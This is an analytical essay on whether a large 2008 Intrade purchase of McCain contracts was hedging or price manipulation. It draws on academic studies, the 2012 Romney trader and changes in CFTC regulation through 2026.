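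Rothschild and Pennock's test trades, which came to $3,686 in the published version, were arbitrages. They earned 6.38 percent after fees in three months and had no measurable effect on the price gap. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that one investor could have made $15,000 to $20,000 in the last few months of the campaign. They suggested that this was too little to interest an institution, and that individuals faced higher costs and more risk.

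The trader who placed about a third of Intrade's bets on Romney in the final two weeks could have made them about seven points more cheaply on Betfair, where Romney's price was roughly 23 instead of 30. Rothschild and Pennock speculated that the trader wanted good publicity for Romney, but they had no direct evidence of this motive. Purchases in those two weeks cannot explain the whole gap, because the exchanges' prices had differed since March 2011.

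Smaller gaps are still common. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) matched equivalent contracts on ten exchanges between 2018 and 2025 and found that their prices differed by 2 to 4 percent on average, even in busy markets. The paper attributes this mainly to traders being unable to cancel a bet on one exchange against the opposite bet on another, so they have to leave money in both until the event is decided. Traders on Intrade and Betfair had the same problem in 2008, but the gap of nine or ten points between those exchanges was more than twice these averages.

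## Intrade's investigation and the dispute over the trader's motive

In a statement on 16 October giving Intrade's explanation of the buying, Delaney wrote that the exchange had reviewed the public record of trades and much non-public information, including orders, positions, accounts, IP addresses, physical addresses and copies of customers' documents. He said staff had also contacted the people involved and that he had spoken to them personally.

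Intrade was satisfied that the "institutional" member it held mainly responsible had traded in good faith and in the ordinary course of its business, and had broken no exchange rules. Delaney believed the firm was using the market "to manage certain risks", meaning to hedge.

Later in the statement, Delaney refers to "those 'institutional' members responsible" for the moves. The plural may be loose wording, or other firms may have played a smaller part, which the word "principally" allows for.

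Delaney did not name the firm or give its line of business, the size of its position or the risks it was managing. He cited privacy in refusing to tell Rogin whether the investor had links to a political campaign. One reader of the statement asked for examples of how such trading could manage risk, and another user asked in reply whether the reader knew what hedging was.

The statement promised more detail on trading volumes and open interest "just as soon as possible". Delaney also expected more cases in which one well-financed party quickly built a large position and perhaps pulled Intrade's price away from prices elsewhere. So Intrade accepted that the firm's orders had moved the market, and disagreed with its critics only about why the firm had placed them.

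The exchange was investigating a customer who paid it commission on every trade, and it had a reputation to protect in Washington. The day before the statement appeared, Strumpf (2008), in *The (Surprisingly) Long History of Political Stock Markets*, warned that the "rogue trader" charge could become a serious concern in the debate over legalizing such markets in the United States. These interests do not make the finding wrong, but no outside body is known to have checked it. Delaney also did not quote the rules he had applied, so readers could not tell whether they prohibited trading to move a price.

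### How the press reported the finding

Rogin's story for Congressional Quarterly survives in two versions, and their opening sentences differ on what Intrade's investigation had revealed. In the version quoted in *Intrade Market Manipulation?*, the investigation had revealed that an investor "has been attempting to artificially boost" the prediction that McCain would win. In the other, which a blogger copied on 17 October, it had revealed that a single investor's purchases "prompted 'unusual' price swings". It is unclear which version came first.

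The milder sentence fairly summarizes what Intrade found. The stronger one presents Intrade's finding about who moved the price as a finding about what the investor intended, although the company had reached almost the opposite conclusion about intent.

Both versions also described the investor's strategy as one that "belies any financial motive", because it had lost money repeatedly. But a hedge against a McCain victory loses money when McCain's chances fall, while the position it protects gains. Intrade could see the losses in the firm's account with the exchange, but those losses did not show whether the firm had gained elsewhere.

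Other writers also treated the political explanation as the natural one. According to Newman, Wolfers told Congressional Quarterly that the buyer was obviously someone who wanted good news for McCain. The New York Times wrote that this explanation would at least look rational to economists, since a boost for McCain might be worth the money wasted on overpriced contracts. Newman's article refers to "the manipulative trader" as if the matter were settled.

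### The case for manipulation

Rothschild and Wolfers had made the main argument for manipulation two weeks before Delaney's statement. An honest buyer tries to limit how much his orders raise the price, while someone who wants McCain to look stronger tries to raise it as much as possible. The orders on Intrade were large and came at quiet hours, when they would move the price most.

The price changes did not last. Rothschild and Wolfers thought it almost impossible that the trader had made money, and inferred an ulterior motive, such as to change how the public saw the race. They conceded that manipulation is "nearly impossible to prove".

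An anonymous reader of Delaney's statement argued that Intrade could settle the question by disclosing when the orders were placed, because an institution building a position would trade when the market was busiest, while a manipulator would trade when it was thinnest. By this test, the buying at 11 p.m. on two consecutive nights looks like manipulation.

The test is not decisive. If those times were Eastern, 11 p.m. was the middle of the working day in parts of Asia, and the published evidence does not show where the orders came from. Two of the bursts also came during the first presidential debate, when many members were probably watching the market. That timing could have suited either a hedger looking for liquidity or a manipulator who wanted the price change to be seen.

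### The case for hedging

Delaney answered the argument about price impact by saying that time is more valuable to an institution than to an ordinary "retail" member. A reader who had spent 20 years in the futures pits agreed. He thought the trader simply had a larger order than the market could handle, and wrote that this happens every day in commodities.

A cautious firm might reasonably pay extra to buy quickly rather than risk a rise in the price. In the invented order book, buying all 7,000 contracts at once added $1,300 to the cost. Spreading the purchase over a day would avoid much of that extra cost, but the price might rise in the meantime, and a three-point rise would cost the firm $2,100.

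Hedging explains one night of buying well, but several weeks of it less well. By Thursday the buyer had seen McCain's price fall back after three bursts of buying, and a firm covering a fixed risk should have learned to wait. The pattern makes more sense if the firm kept taking on new risks, but Delaney did not say that it did.

Several readers thought the buying was too obvious to be manipulation. One argued that a manipulator could have had more effect for less money by buying in small amounts, a few points above the market. This has some support from 2007, when someone apparently held up Clinton's price for two weeks for about $10,000. But a manipulator who wanted news coverage might prefer a sudden jump. Another reader thought the buyer was paying for a talking point to build momentum for McCain. The stories that followed were mostly about suspicious trading and are unlikely to have helped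 him.

Silver thought that the trader buying McCain contracts on 22 September was also buying contracts on Hillary Clinton, who had already lost the nomination. He suspected a bet that some disqualifying event would remove Obama from the race. Silver was guessing, because he could not see the accounts, although Intrade did list Clinton's contract as affected "to a far lesser extent". Buying Clinton contracts does not make McCain look stronger, so if the same firm placed those orders, they look more like a bet against Obama, made either for profit or as a hedge.

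### What the cover cost

On 2 October, a firm that wanted 10,000 McCain contracts to cover a $100,000 loss, like the bookmaker in the earlier example, would have paid $36,000 on Intrade. Obama's price of 74 on Betfair implies about 26 for McCain, so the same cover would have cost about $26,000 there. Intrade would have been about $10,000 more expensive, a difference of more than a third of the Betfair price.

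A hedger would accept this only if it could not use Betfair or was in a great hurry. Hurry seems unlikely, because a firm that kept buying for weeks had time to open an account and move money. Lack of access is more plausible, since an American firm could not use Betfair and would have found Iowa's $500 limit far too low.

A manipulator would have paid the same premium, because raising McCain's price on Betfair would have influenced few American journalists. The extra $10,000 is therefore evidence against the hedging explanation only if the firm could have traded on Betfair.

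Intrade's other contracts provide further evidence on whether the firm cared about cost. The firm split its orders between buying McCain and selling Obama, which reduces the price impact on each. A careful hedger would do this, but so would a manipulator, who would want the two prices to move together. Intrade's contract on a Republican victory would also have paid out if McCain won, and at one point it was cheaper than McCain's own contract. A careful hedger would then have bought any Republican contracts on sale first, though there may have been few in such a thin market.

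### Records that could settle the question

Price data cannot separate the two explanations, but the following records might:

| Record | Evidence of a hedge | Evidence of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's positions outside Intrade | A large loss if McCain won, already in place before the orders | No such exposure, or one much smaller than the Intrade position |
| Instructions to the person placing the orders | A number of contracts to buy | A price to reach, or a time when people would be watching |
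| Intrade holdings after each burst | Contracts kept for as long as the risk lasted | Contracts sold again while the risk remained |
| Access to Betfair | None, or an account already used to its limit | A funded account left unused |

Intrade had records of the holdings. The other records belonged to the firm, and Delaney did not say whether he had seen them or had relied on what the firm's staff told him.

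Newman proposes nine factors that a court or regulator could check afterward. Six concern the trading and its results, including whether someone bought rapidly at rising prices, bought very large amounts for the market, or left a price gap between exchanges. The McCain orders fit most of these six, but so would the orders of any large hedger in a hurry. The other three are the trader's party membership, the trader's history of campaign donations, and whether the candidate's policies would help or hurt the trader personally.

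The factor about policies is the most useful of the nine, provided the court asks whether a McCain presidency would help or hurt the firm financially. A firm that would lose money under McCain has a reason to buy his contract as a hedge, while one that would gain has no such risk to cover and has a reason to want him to win.

### The Romney trader of 2012

Four years later, Intrade gave researchers trading records that identified each buyer's and seller's account by an anonymous number, which nobody outside the company had for 2008. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, studied all of the roughly 300,000 transactions in Intrade's 2012 presidential market over two years and followed what each of 6,300 accounts bought, sold, won and lost.

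The trader behind about a third of the late bets on Romney, known as Trader B, traded about two million contracts in all, always betting on Romney or against Obama, and lost $6.9 million. Trader B mostly left large standing orders in the book, whereas the 2008 buyer quickly took other people's offers. On the afternoon of election day, the book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 points and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Most of these orders were Trader B's, according to the account data. These orders kept Intrade's prices almost still for hours while Betfair's moved towards Obama. Trader B spent over $375,000 on this in 90 minutes that evening, then stopped at about 9 p.m., and Obama's price jumped to Betfair's level.

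Rothschild and Sethi considered three possible motives. One was that Trader B believed Romney was underpriced. Romney was cheaper on Betfair, which makes this less likely, but an American would have found it hard to bet there.

Trader B might also have been hedging. In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with George W. Bush's chances. If the same link had held with Romney in 2012, someone who had bet on a falling stock market could have bought Romney contracts to cover the risk that he would win and shares would rise. Rothschild and Sethi looked for this link in the first debate, when Obama's price fell from 71 to 66. Stock futures also slipped a little, and on election night they rose modestly when the networks called the race for Obama. A Romney bet would therefore have been a poor hedge against a rising market, but Rothschild and Sethi could not exclude a hedge against some narrower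 risk.

The remaining explanation was an attempt to distort the price. They doubted that the motive was financial, because pushing up Romney's price would not have lifted the stock market. They found it more plausible that Trader B wanted to help Romney's fundraising, his campaign's morale or his supporters' turnout. Trader B's loss was small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. Still, they described their evidence only as "suggestive of manipulation".

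Rothschild and Sethi had every trade but could not question the trader or see any positions outside Intrade. In 2008 Delaney had the trades and could question the firm, but he did not publish the records or the firm's answers. The "certain risks" in his statement could be the sort of narrow exposure that Rothschild and Sethi could not test for.

### The law in 2008

Even proof of intent might not have led to a prosecution. Rothschild and Wolfers wrote that prediction markets came under gambling rather than financial regulation, "and hence market manipulation is not illegal". Newman says more cautiously that no US law clearly regulated political prediction markets. Only the Iowa Electronic Markets had explicit permission to operate, through letters from staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The CFTC asked the public in May 2008 how it should treat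 contracts on events, but had not responded by early 2010. Intrade's own rules are the only ones known to have been applied to the McCain orders.

Newman argues that futures law would have fit the case poorly even if it had applied. To prove manipulation, the CFTC had to show that the accused could influence prices, specifically intended to do so, and caused artificial prices.

In a commodity market, a court can judge whether a futures price is artificial by comparing it with the current price of the commodity itself. If wheat for delivery next week costs far more than wheat in a warehouse today, something is probably wrong. There was no such underlying price for a McCain presidency. Intrade's prices could be compared with Betfair's odds, but a gap between the two would not show which was wrong. Courts also compare a futures price with prices from the same season in earlier years, but Newman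 points out that each election happens only once.

She also thinks the specific intent requirement suits political manipulation poorly, because futures law assumes that a manipulator moves the price to make a profit, whereas a political manipulator may be willing to lose money to change what people believe. This objection is less convincing, because someone who raises McCain's price to impress voters still intends to raise the price. By Newman's own account, a charge of *attempted* manipulation required only that intent and some act to carry it out, not an artificial price. The bigger problem would have been proving what the firm intended.

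Newman advised the CFTC to leave these markets largely alone, since manipulators tend to lose money and other traders profit by correcting them.

### The regulator's powers in 2026

The CFTC later sued Intrade, alleging that the exchange let Americans trade options without being registered, and Intrade closed its US customers' accounts in December 2012. The agency has since claimed much wider powers. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule the CFTC proposed in June, asserts the agency's exclusive jurisdiction over event contracts that count as futures or swaps. An exchange that offers these to the public must register and follow the agency's requirements. The proposal also lists politics among the subjects on which people use event contracts to hedge, the use Delaney described in 2008.

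The rule concerns which contracts an exchange may offer. The CFTC approved the final version on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). In an advisory reproduced by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, the CFTC claims "full authority to police illegal trading practices" on registered exchanges. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that those exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. In 2008, only Intrade knew who had bought the McCain contracts.

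The CFTC settled its first case of manipulation in a prediction market on 31 July 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how Santos, a former congressman, traded a contract on whether he would attend the president's address to Congress in February. He bought "yes" contracts, posted a question about which suit to wear, and sold after the price rose. Another post lowered the price, and a video in which he promised to attend raised it again. He then bought "no" contracts and sold them at a profit after posting that he was watching the speech from an airport.

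Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay an equal penalty and stay out of the regulated markets for three years. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*.

The Santos case is a weak precedent for the McCain orders. Santos could decide whether the event happened, and the CFTC found that he had misled the public about his plans. The firm that bought the McCain contracts in 2008 could not decide who won the election, and nobody has accused it of making a false statement.

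Some exchanges now have broader rules. Kalshi bars anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it, and has used this rule to suspend candidates who bet on their own races. Such a rule would have made one of Rogin's unanswered questions important, because it could have barred a member who worked for McCain's campaign from buying his contract, whatever the member's motive.
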